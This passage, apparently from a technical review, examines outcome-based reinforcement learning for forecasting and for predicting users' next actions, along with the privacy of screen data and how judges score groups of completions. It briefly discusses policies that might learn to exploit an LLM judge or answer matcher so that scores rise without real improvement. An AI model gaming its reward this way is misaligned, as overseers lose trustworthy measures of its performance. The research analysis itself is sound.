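The much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196. A third of Phi-4's improvement also appeared in the control with random rankings. Turtel and colleagues suspect that Phi-4, whose knowledge ended earlier, learned from the news articles in the training prompts. The rest of the improvement must come from the outcomes.

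But a ranking discards the size of each error. If an event has a 70% chance, a 90% forecast will be closer to the outcome than a 70% forecast seven times out of ten, so the exaggerated forecast usually ranks higher. Turtel and colleagues note that the Brier score mitigates overconfidence by penalizing large errors more heavily. This holds for their test but not for their training, because ranking forecasts by squared error gives the same order as ranking them by absolute error.

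The results are consistent with training pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%. After training, 33% of the DeepSeek model's forecasts came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, up from 23%. The share that missed by more than 71 points also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%. The push helped overall, probably because the original models hedged too much, but it would harm a model that was already confident enough.

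### Reinforcement learning on market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) then used the score itself as the reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received the worst possible score, −1.

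Ordinary GRPO made the model overconfident because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the group's forecasts are 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%. When the event happens, the rewards are close together and the 99% forecast gains very little. In the one case in ten when it doesn't happen, the rewards are far apart and the 99% forecast loses heavily. Averaged over both outcomes, the undivided advantage is highest for the 90% forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the frequent small gains larger relative to the rare large loss, so the average advantage becomes −0.08 for the 90% forecast and +0.76 for the 99% forecast. In a group of two, the divided advantages are always +1 and −1, so GRPO learns only from which forecast ranked higher, as DPO does.

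The results supported this reasoning. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%. A different fault then appeared, in which some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. The reward depends only on the final number, so it doesn't directly affect the quality of the text before it. The researchers added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced both faults without eliminating them.

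They also tried ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group average and does not divide by the standard deviation. For the final models, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The policy saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. On a second pass, a policy can start to memorize the outcome, including any part of it that was due to chance. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe that cites this work, makes two passes over its 1,024 questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first.

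The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. A missing forecast counted as 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models clearly improved on the original model, but the evidence that they beat o1, a leading reasoning model when the experiment began, is weaker. The ReMax model's lead over o1 was statistically significant but may come partly from combining seven forecasts, and the modified GRPO model's lead was not significant. Both trained models were much less accurate than the market.

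Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting. For every question, the model bought one share of "yes" if its forecast probability was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying one cent extra for fees. The model trained with ReMax made a profit of $52 on $433 spent, compared with $39 for o1. Most of the profit came from questions the market had priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

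A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still make money this way, as long as it tends to be right about whether the price is too high or too low. But the profits are weak evidence of skill, because every model made money, including the untrained one. The simulation also assumes that a bettor could always buy at the last quoted price plus a cent, which is doubtful in a thinly traded market. Turtel and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate of returns in financial markets.

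### The Future-as-Label experiment

*Future-as-Label*, from January 2026, applied the method to a larger model and to questions that did not need a betting market. Turtel and colleagues used the frozen resolver, under a time mask, to generate 5,620 yes-or-no questions from news articles about politics, economics and companies. The same resolver supplied the outcomes. They trained the model on 5,120 questions with prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on 500 later ones. They also tested it on 293 questions written by people on Metaculus. The events were a few days to several weeks ahead.

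Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote four completions, each with a chain of reasoning that ended in a probability. The reward was the log score, and probabilities were kept between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no mistake could produce an infinite loss. GRPO subtracted the group's average reward from each completion's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. Training ran for 160 steps of 32 questions, which was one pass through the data, and the researchers did not use test results to decide when to stop.

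The trained model was compared with the original model, with the median of seven forecasts from the original, and with Qwen3-235B, a model of the same generation about seven times as large.

| Test and model | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus, 293 questions** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.7210 | 0.2472 | 0.2175 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | −0.7000 | 0.2390 | 0.2289 |
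| Qwen3-235B | −0.6828 | 0.2111 | 0.1905 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.5738 | 0.1793 | 0.1042 |
| **Generated, 500 questions** | | | |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.7166 | 0.2432 | 0.1732 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | −0.7045 | 0.2481 | 0.1864 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.7138 | 0.2260 | 0.1695 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.5978 | 0.1979 | 0.0598 |

The Brier score improved by 27% on Metaculus and 19% on the generated questions. The Metaculus result is more persuasive because people outside the project wrote the questions and the policy had never trained on any like them. Turtel and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger on Metaculus because its questions are about prominent events with more news coverage.

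The original model was a weak starting point, though. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, and the model was barely better than that by one measure and worse by the other. Much of the gain could come from correcting its overconfidence. Shifting the forecasts in each calibration bin to close that bin's gap would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the calibration error. On Metaculus that square is 0.047, or 70% of the improvement from training. This estimate is generous because it assumes a correction fitted to the test questions themselves. A fair comparison would include the original model with its probabilities adjusted on the training questions. The experiment has no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about events rather than from correcting overconfidence.

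All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the pipeline that produced the questions and so benefits from good results. They have published the model and the data, so others can repeat the tests.

### Forecasts written in words

Many useful questions, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine, have no fixed list of answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, argue that these questions also make better training material than yes-or-no questions. Poor reasoning reaches the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, and the reward then reinforces it, but it seldom reaches the right answer to an open question.

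Chandak and colleagues had one language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles and another filter them, which left 52,183. Each question has a short answer, usually a name or a place. The policy gives its best guess and a probability p that the guess is correct. A small language model then decides whether the guess and the recorded answer mean the same thing, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". This is a much narrower task than judging quality, and the matching was at least 95% accurate in manual checks. They also used a different matching model for testing, in case the policy had learned to exploit the first one.

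Once the matcher has decided, a formula can take over again. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score to a single guess:

score = 1 − (1 − p)² if the guess is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If the guess has a chance c of being right, stating a probability p gives an expected score of 2cp − p². This is highest when p equals c, so the honest probability is still the best one to state, and it scores c² on average. Because c is squared, guessing on hard questions gets little reward. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero a policy gets by answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The policy trained on this score gave that answer on about 40% of questions.

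The remedy was to add a point for a correct answer. The 10% guess then earns 0.11 on average, and the extra point does not distort the stated probability because it depends only on whether the guess is correct. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and the policy became more accurate with equally good Brier scores. A third policy, rewarded only for correct answers, had a negative average score, worse than if it had always stated zero confidence. Such overconfidence is expected when the reward does not depend on the stated probability.

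The final model has eight billion parameters. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, it had a better adapted Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about 15 times as large, though several larger models named the right answer more often. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B was still clearly better than the final model. In a comparison with 20,000 training questions each, training on yes-or-no questions alone barely improved open-ended forecasts, and training on open-ended questions alone did not help on Metaculus. Training on a mixture of both types gave the best compromise.

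Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%. Their detailed results show 15% fewer violations on average by one measure, although the main text gives 44%. On the check of an event and its opposite, the model became 46% worse after training. Scoring each forecast separately does not directly reward consistency between forecasts.

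They did not attempt longer written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. A matcher can compare a predicted name with the correct one, but a paragraph about how a coalition will break up may be right about the timing and wrong about the cause.

### Trained models and human forecasters

Later work by others also finds that training on outcomes improves calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), an open model that uses only three billion of its parameters at a time was trained on about 2,100 questions to search for evidence and forecast. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly all. The paper's headline claim, that the model beat every frontier model tested, deserves little weight. Its Brier score was 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the comparison concentrates on 104 questions that the market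 had priced between 30% and 70%. A difference that small could easily be chance, and always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.250.

The best AI forecasters have come close to the best human ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of every model (*How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). By July 2026 the institute had concluded that the best models were probably level with them (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

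Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with a fixed record on different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment cites a leaderboard on which superforecasters lead the nearest model by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets. The company has an interest in the answer, but its criticism of the comparison is sound. Its own evidence has the same weakness, because the human score on market questions rests on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code.

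Forecasting tournaments ask people and AI systems the same questions. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing companies, cautions that such tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests. Even so, the leading systems now seem close to the best human forecasters.

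Outcome rewards don't account for most of this progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the leading forecasters as specialized systems that startups build around language models, with general-purpose models about six months behind. According to the Hindustan Times, the startups combine models from several companies and buy data that the public models can't easily access. They also replay old questions to see which instructions would have produced better forecasts. This method uses later-observed outcomes, but to change the instructions rather than the model's weights. The smaller models trained directly on outcomes have improved greatly from their starting points, but they remained well behind the market in the 2025 Polymarket test.

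Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, are harder for AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Outcome rewards can help only partly, because if the Democrats lose, no one can observe what the market would have done had they won, so a forecast about that case can't be scored.

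## Predicting what a person will do next

A formula can score a forecast of the probability that a bill will pass, and a small model can check whether two names refer to the same person. Predictions of what someone will do on her phone in the next two minutes are harder to score because the outcome has no single short description. She may reply to a message and then look for a recipe, and two careful observers would describe this in different words. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model on outcomes of this kind in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. They call the task next action prediction and the model LongNAP, for long-context next action predictor.

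The policy receives the last 16 events on a person's device and predicts the next eight. An event is a short description of something the person did, such as scrolling through a list of rental flats, and covers about 15 seconds on average. The input therefore covers about four minutes and the prediction about two. The people in the recordings never saw the predictions, so their later actions are unaffected outcomes and suit replay.

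### From screenshots to events

The data come from the Human Screenome Project, which holds about 170 million time-lapse screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues selected 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for a month, and kept their screenshots from 16 March to 12 April 2021. These 1.9 million screenshots cover 1,837 hours of use. Because they were private, they were probably not in any language model's original training data, which would have been the most direct route for leakage.

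Software called NAPsack discarded near-identical screenshots and passed the rest to a vision-language model, which wrote about 360,000 event descriptions. These descriptions are both the policy's input and the outcomes against which the judge scores its predictions, and no separate resolver checks them. If the vision-language model regularly mistook a banking app for a shopping app, the judge would reward the policy for predicting shopping when the user was banking.

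Shaikh and colleagues tested NAPsack's descriptions against 354 labels that people had verified. Two of the researchers made these labels from recordings of one researcher's screen, by picking the best machine-written descriptions and correcting them by hand. This probably makes the software look slightly better than it is, because a corrected description stays close to the machine's wording. The recordings also included clicks and keystrokes, which the phone data lack, so the describing model had less information when it labelled the phone data. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the labels used for training are noisy and that their errors carry through to training.

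### One prediction from start to finish

The policy is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Suppose a researcher is browsing idly when she gets a notification and opens an email with reviews of her paper. The policy first writes some short reasoning about what might follow, for instance that she may revise the paper. Software then uses this text to search a memory of notes from earlier predictions. Each note pairs past events with the policy's reasoning about them.

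The search matches keywords and discounts older notes, so a note from yesterday keeps 61% of its matching score and a note from last week keeps only 3%. The software returns five of the ten best matches that do not repeat each other. In this example, the notes might record that the researcher puts off writing, prefers Slack for messages and likes to delegate. The policy reasons again using these notes, concludes that she will probably message her coauthors to divide up the revisions, and writes eight predicted actions.

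A judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the predicted actions with the recorded ones and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. This score is the reward. In training, the policy makes four attempts at each prediction, and the judge scores all four in one call to make them easier to tell apart. GRPO then updates the policy. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so the policy also learns what to search for. The software saves the reasoning from the best of the four attempts as a new note.

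The policy can retrieve only notes dated at or before the moment of prediction, so the time mask also covers its memory. But each note carries the time of its prediction, about two minutes before the outcome became known. If one training example starts a single event after another, the policy could retrieve a note that the software selected using events still to come. The leak is probably small, because the note doesn't record those events and a choice among four attempts reveals little about them. A live system would have to wait for the eighth event before choosing which note to save.

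Shaikh and colleagues trained on each person's events in chronological order for ten passes, emptying the memory before each new pass. In some examples, they also randomly withheld or reordered the retrieved notes, which kept training from collapsing when the memory was emptied. Ten passes would be risky with yes-or-no forecasts, where Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting after one. Shaikh and colleagues used a separate week of validation data to guard against memorization, and scores on it were still rising when training stopped.

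### What a similarity score means

The published examples make the scores easier to interpret. A model produced the lower-scoring predictions in the table, and Shaikh and colleagues wrote the higher-scoring ones by hand to illustrate the upper part of the scale.

| What the person did | Prediction from a model | Prediction written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up cricket World Cup standings, checked charts of a training run, opened a chat | 0.05: searched and scrolled on Twitter | 0.82: the same steps, with a different team and a different chart |
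| Clicked eight price markers on a property map | 0.20: browsed and filtered listings on a property site | 0.78: clicked eight markers, five of them correct |
| Switched repeatedly between a cricket video and a training dashboard | 0.42: stayed with the cricket video | 0.72: switched between the two in the right order, with some different clicks |

The score doesn't measure the share of steps predicted correctly. The prediction in the second example had the person browsing the right kind of site but scored only 0.20, while the one in the third missed the dashboard altogether and scored 0.42. Shaikh and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as meaning that the two sequences contain broadly the same actions, though the details or order may differ.

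Unlike a proper scoring rule, the reward also doesn't train the policy to express uncertainty. Suppose that at this point in her day a user opens the budget spreadsheet 60% of the time and her email 40% of the time. Predicting the spreadsheet gets a higher average reward than predicting the email, so training pushes every completion towards the spreadsheet. The completions contain no probabilities, and conveying that the email was nearly as likely would not increase the reward.

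### Results for familiar and unfamiliar users

In the main experiment, Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 20 people. They used the first two weeks of a person's data, about 9,100 events on average, for training, the third week for validation and the fourth for testing. They compared these models with Gemini 3.0 Flash and the untrained Qwen model, each with and without relevant examples from the person's past, and with a Qwen model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the recorded next actions.

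Two of the researchers also made 300 comparisons by eye. In each one, they saw what the user had done and predictions from two of the methods, then chose the prediction that matched better.

| Method | Mean similarity from the judge | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recent events only | 0.18 | 33% |
| Qwen, with past examples | 0.20 | 45% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 29.5% |
| Gemini, recent events only | 0.26 | 55% |
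| Gemini, with past examples | 0.27 | 58.5% |
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79% |

LongNAP's mean similarity was 79% higher than supervised fine-tuning's and, coincidentally, it also won 79% of its comparisons against all the other methods combined. The human comparisons matter because LongNAP trained on the same judge that supplied the test scores, and the other methods did not. The two researchers had a stake in the result, and 300 comparisons over six methods give each win rate a margin of error of about seven points. Still, LongNAP's 20-point lead over the next best method is too large for the judge's preferences alone to explain.

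The judge placed fine-tuning slightly above the other two uses of Qwen, but the researchers placed it last. One possible reason for the low rank is that a model that learns exact wording spends much of its training on details, such as the name of a button, that are little help in working out what the person is trying to do.

LongNAP had the highest mean score for each of the 20 people, but the size of the gain varied. For one person, who used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, Gemini with past examples scored 0.42 and LongNAP scored 0.46. LongNAP raised the score from 0.24 to 0.39 for another person, who spent the days house-hunting and the evenings on social media. An average of 0.38 is close to the score of the third example above, in which the model predicted the right activity for part of the time and missed the rest. A single prediction reached 0.5 in 17.1% of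 cases. With 20 attempts, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases, though a user could not tell which.

Predictions tended to be better when those 20 attempts were similar in meaning. Shaikh and colleagues converted each attempt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. In the tenth of each person's cases where the attempts were most alike, 25.9% of predictions reached 0.5, compared with 10.3% where they were least alike. An assistant could use this measure to stay silent when the attempts differ widely, but about three in four predictions would still score below 0.5 even when the attempts are most alike.

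The second experiment tested whether a model could predict the behavior of people it had not been trained on. Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people, used five more for validation and tested it on the remaining five, with a separate memory for each person. It scored about 0.26 on average, 13% above Gemini with past examples, but only matched Gemini for two of the five people. Models trained individually for the same five people had averaged 0.38. The two tests did not use identical data, so the difference is approximate, but most of LongNAP's advantage seems to come from learning about the particular person.

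*DRACULA* (2026) offers some support for this from a different task, predicting which actions people would want an AI research assistant to carry out. Most models did little better than chance. Showing a model the same user's past choices helped more than showing it an equal number of examples drawn from all users.

### What reasoning and memory contributed

Shaikh and colleagues retrained the model for five of the 20 people with one component missing at a time.

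| Version | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Complete LongNAP | 0.38 |
| Trained on events in random order | 0.34 |
| Without the memory search | 0.32 |
| Without written reasoning | 0.30 |

Each component helped on average, although predictions for two of the five people were about as good without the memory search. Supervised fine-tuning averages roughly 0.20 for these five, so more than half of the gain remained without the reasoning. This suggests the reward was an important part of the improvement. However, no version lacked both reasoning and memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on outcomes.

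The reasoning also changed over the course of training. The text the policy wrote for searching shrank to about ten tokens and came to resemble what people type into a search engine, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube". The reasoning before the final prediction settled at about 85 tokens and often described a person's habits. These descriptions are plausible, but the reward depends only on the predicted actions, so a false note that somebody procrastinates could still lead to good predictions. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning is accurate.

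### What the study leaves open

The evidence comes from a small, narrow group. All 19 participants with known demographic details lived in the United States, 14 were women, and 16 identified as White. The phones recorded only what happened on screen, so if a user stopped reading because a child came into the room, the record would show the interruption but not its cause. Shaikh and colleagues also tested only one combination of history and horizon, so the study doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines beyond two minutes.

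They ran out of budget while the models were still improving, and suggest that the results may be a lower bound. That is plausible for somewhat longer runs, but they also warn that with longer training the policy may learn to exploit the judge. The score would then keep rising without the predictions getting better. Models from one family described the events, supplied the reward and measured the final result, which makes such a failure harder to notice.

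An online version, PowerNAP, records and trains at the same time. The software labels events as they happen, queues them, trains on each once and then deletes the data, but it never empties the memory. The delay is only two minutes, so outdated completions should cause little trouble. However, PowerNAP is a demonstration, and the reported results all come from replay.

Accurate prediction may not be what a user needs. For example, Shaikh and colleagues note that a habitual procrastinator might not want software that helps them procrastinate. They have also built a simple assistant that carries out predicted actions, and once it does, the prediction affects the outcome.

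### Simulating what people write

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same month, predicts what a person will write instead of what she will do. The policy receives a user's profile and something to respond to, such as a news video or a post about a family conflict, and writes a prediction of that user's response. The user's real response serves as the outcome.

Their method addresses a weakness in rewarding a whole response with a single number. Suppose the real commenter sympathizes with the victims of a wildfire, opposes the government's policy and writes sarcastically. One completion gets only the sympathy right, another only the opposition and a third only the sarcasm. A judge may reasonably give all three the same score, and the model then learns nothing about which part of each was right.

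Wu and colleagues therefore also train the policy to describe the belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or communication style behind a response, one at a time. For emotion, the policy might write "sympathy for the victims", and the judge scores that description against the real comment. In other training examples, the policy reasons about these states and then writes the full response. In both cases the judge sees four completions together. It lists up to three key points in the real response, rates how well each completion covers each point, and penalizes unsupported or irrelevant additions.

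Nobody recorded the commenter's emotions, though, so the judge infers them from the comment. A high score therefore means only that the description fits the text, and a sarcastic comment can come from either anger or boredom. Scoring the predicted full response has a firmer basis because the real response is available for comparison.

Wu and colleagues assembled 216,000 responses by 26,000 people, including book reviews, replies to political blogs, emails and messages to AI assistants. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on earlier material and tested it on later material. The table shows average scores across six datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

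| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 8.6 |
| Untrained model | 9.5 |
| GRPO on whole responses, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, since both methods reward responses and differ mainly in the additional training on states. HumanLM outperformed the best alternative by an average of 16.3% across the datasets. Fine-tuning made the model worse. According to Wu and colleagues, the fine-tuned model's responses imitated people's tone well but were too long and often took the opposite side from the real user. LongNAP's fine-tuned baseline had a similar weakness, so the results of both studies support scoring predictions by their meaning over imitating the exact words of the outcome.

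HumanLM used GPT-5-mini to supply the training rewards and a model from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, for testing, so a habit that only the training judge favored would have scored lower in the test. However, the data are public, and the base model may already have been trained on some of the responses. The emails, for example, come from the Enron collection, which has been online for two decades. Sorting the material by date does not prevent this problem. The low scores suggest that the model had memorized little, and all but one of the methods used the same base model, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores.

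Wu and colleagues also recruited 111 people online, who each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it. HumanLM's version was the closest in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9% for GRPO on whole responses. Both differences in ratings were statistically significant. The paper gives two different figures for the share of people who found HumanLM's response largely similar to their own, 55.9% and 68.6%, so neither is safe to rely on.

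### Longer records and simpler baselines

Much of daily life is repetitive, so predicting that a person will carry on as before can score well. Shaikh and colleagues compared LongNAP only with other language models, so it is unclear how well this baseline would have done. *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes it and covers physical as well as digital behaviour. One volunteer wore camera glasses for 126 days and recorded nearly 800 hours. Language models turned the video into descriptions at five levels, from actions of about five seconds to activities of about 40 minutes. The test also includes week-long recordings of six other people.

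Meng and colleagues score predictions with a formula. A missing or superfluous action costs 1, and a substituted action costs less the closer it is in meaning to the real one. If D is the lowest total cost of turning a prediction of n actions into the recorded sequence of m actions, then

S = 1 − D / max(m, n)

If the person makes coffee, sits down and opens her laptop, and the prediction leaves out the coffee, D is 1 and S is 0.67. A position-by-position comparison would find no match. Meng and colleagues then rescale S so that random predictions score 0. When they checked the measure of meaning against human rankings of single actions, it agreed with people 93% of the time, slightly more often than four language model judges did.

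On this scale, repeating the last action scored 0.19 for predicting the next action, and leading models scored between 0.32 and 0.34. For the next ten actions, repetition scored 0.14 and the leading models 0.18 to 0.19. These scores overstate the models' lead, because each model was scored on the best of three attempts, while repetition had one. None of these models had trained on the volunteer's behaviour, so the results show how well models can predict it from general knowledge, not how much outcome rewards could improve their predictions.

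Giving these models more history improved their predictions little. Scores usually peaked at around 50 past events, and for the briefest actions they then declined. A system that could search the person's earlier records did no better overall than models limited to those 50. Shaikh and colleagues similarly found that past examples raised Gemini's score by only 0.01, but their trained policy scored 0.06 lower without its memory. The two studies use different data and scores, but together they suggest that a long record is of limited use until a model has learned which parts of it matter. *PraMem* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a dedicated memory for predicting a user's next action from a long history.

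No judge is needed when there are few possible actions. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) counts a prediction as correct only if it exactly matches a web user's next action. On 985 actions by 15 users, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 25.7% of the time when given a model-inferred description of the user, and 17.1% when given the reference description. Exact matching avoids a judge's bias, but it gives no credit for nearly correct predictions, so most completions in a group would get the same reward of zero.

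Larger datasets are appearing too. *Act2Intention* (2026) contains more than 700,000 actions across 52 phone apps, about twice as many actions as LongNAP's dataset. However, an automated process generated some of these actions, so not all of them record what a person was observed to do.

### The privacy of the record

A model that predicts a person's actions needs to read her messages, bank balance and medical appointments. Stanford's ethics board approved the use of the phone data for LongNAP, and all training took place on secure servers. The researchers used Gemini to describe the screenshots because the university had approved only Google's cloud services for handling health data. They concede that an individual user could hardly arrange such precautions. They also expect people to disclose more than they would like, since the recording requires no effort and a helpful assistant is tempting.

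Shaikh and colleagues would prefer to run and train the model on the user's own device. LongNAP already allows part of this, because the notes in its memory can stay local. Developers could also avoid fine-tuning the model's weights on any one person. This would reduce accuracy, and the cross-user experiment suggests that the reduction would be considerable. For models too large to run locally, Shaikh and colleagues suggest using a small local model to remove private details, sharing information only where the context makes it appropriate, or routing requests so that the provider cannot link them to each other.

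Removing private details often makes a person's behaviour harder to predict. For example, a two o'clock appointment at a clinic explains most of what someone will do at half past one. Meng and colleagues masked faces, passwords and addresses in their recordings and altered the voices, but they kept message text that described behaviour. They acknowledge that months of context may still contain identifying clues.

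Local processing has become more practical. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a screen-watching assistant for ten people for a week on a single consumer graphics card, and collected only counts of helpful suggestions, unhelpful suggestions and requests for help. Local processing protects users from the company that makes the model, but not from an employer or partner who controls the device. Shao and colleagues warn that the same software could be used for surveillance, and call for consent that users can withdraw. A user's consent doesn't cover the friends and colleagues whose messages appear on the user's screen.

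## Scoring a whole group of completions in one judge call

GRPO learns from the differences in reward between completions for the same prompt, so a judge that supplies those rewards has to get the differences right. How high or low it scores overall matters much less. This is the argument for group scoring, in which the judge reads and scores all the completions of a group in one call. LongNAP's judge scored four sets of predicted actions this way, and HumanLM's judge scored four predicted responses.

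### From one prompt to a group of advantages

Suppose the policy makes four predictions from a user's current activity, and she then opens the budget spreadsheet, edits a chart and emails it to a colleague. Software writes a prompt for the judge that contains the context, the recorded outcome, the four predictions, shuffled and numbered, and a scale from 0 to 1. A good scale describes its levels. For example, 0.3 might mean the right application but the wrong task. The judge returns a short explanation and a score for each prediction. The software checks that every prediction has exactly one valid score, subtracts the group's average from each score and passes the resulting advantages to GRPO.

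The same procedure works without a recorded outcome. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function for training agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), gives the judge the full records of several attempts at a task. The judge infers the goal from the agent's instructions and scores how well each attempt achieved it, from 0 to 1. In OpenPipe's toy example, the task is to tell a joke about computers. A pun about computers crashing parties scores 0.9, a weaker joke 0.5 and a fact about the colour of the sky 0.1. These scores are the judge's opinion, because it has no record of how people reacted to the jokes, whereas in the spreadsheet example it only needs to compare each prediction with a record of what happened.

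With group scoring, one malformed reply from the judge loses the scores for the whole group, whereas a failed call for a single completion loses only one score. OpenPipe's recommended setting leaves groups with lost scores out of training.

### What the calls cost

Instead of scoring the whole group at once, a judge can score each completion separately or compare completions in pairs. For a group of G completions, separate scoring takes G calls, and comparing every pair once takes G(G − 1)/2 calls. The table also estimates how much text the judge must read, assuming 2,000 tokens of context, outcome and instructions, and 200 tokens per completion.

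| Method | Calls, group of 4 | Calls, group of 16 | Tokens read, group of 4 | Tokens read, group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole group | 1 | 1 | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| One call per completion | 4 | 16 | 8,800 | 35,200 |
| Every pair once | 6 | 120 | 14,400 | 288,000 |
| Every pair in both orders | 12 | 240 | 28,800 | 576,000 |

Scoring a group in one call saves tokens mostly because the judge reads the context only once. The saving is large for next-action prediction, where the context is long and the predictions are short. A group of 16 research reports of 5,000 tokens each would need 82,000 tokens in one call and 112,000 in separate calls, so the saving is modest and the single prompt is very long. OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts per group and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge.

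One advantage of separate calls is that they can all run at once and share a fixed standard. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model writes a list of yes-or-no criteria once for each prompt, and the software stores the list and applies it to every completion. With ten criteria and 16 completions this takes 160 calls, but each is short. A yes-or-no criterion also leaves less room for one call to be more lenient than another.

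### Why a judge's severity cancels out

Language model judges often score the same completions higher in one call than in another. One call may give the four predictions 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and another may give them 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. Every score in the second set is 0.4 higher, so the advantages are identical.

To compare this with separate calls, write the score of completion i as its quality q_i plus a shift b_i, which is the leniency of the call that scored it. With bars for group averages, the advantage is

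A_i = (q_i − q̄) + (b_i − b̄)

In a group call, every completion has the same shift, so the second term is zero. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same result holds for the version of GRPO that also divides by the standard deviation, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the standard deviation.

Separate calls can each shift the scores by a different amount. The last two columns of the table show the scores if the calls for predictions 1 and 4 happen to be lenient and those for 2 and 3 severe.

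| Prediction | Severe group call | Lenient group call | Advantage from either | Separate calls | Advantage from separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch a video | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 2. Keep working in a spreadsheet | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.05 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 3. Open the budget and edit a chart | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 4. Open the budget and correct the totals | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.05 | 0.7 | +0.25 |

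The best prediction now has a negative advantage and the worst has a positive one, so the update makes the model more likely to predict that she will watch a video.

This example is deliberately extreme. If separate calls were all equally lenient, the shift would cancel there too. The number of ranking errors depends on how much leniency varies between calls compared with the real differences in quality. Suppose two predictions differ in quality by 0.1, and the shifts are independent between calls and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Separate calls would then put the two predictions in the wrong order about 24% of the time. As a policy improves at a task, its completions tend to become closer in quality, so the same variation causes more errors late in training.

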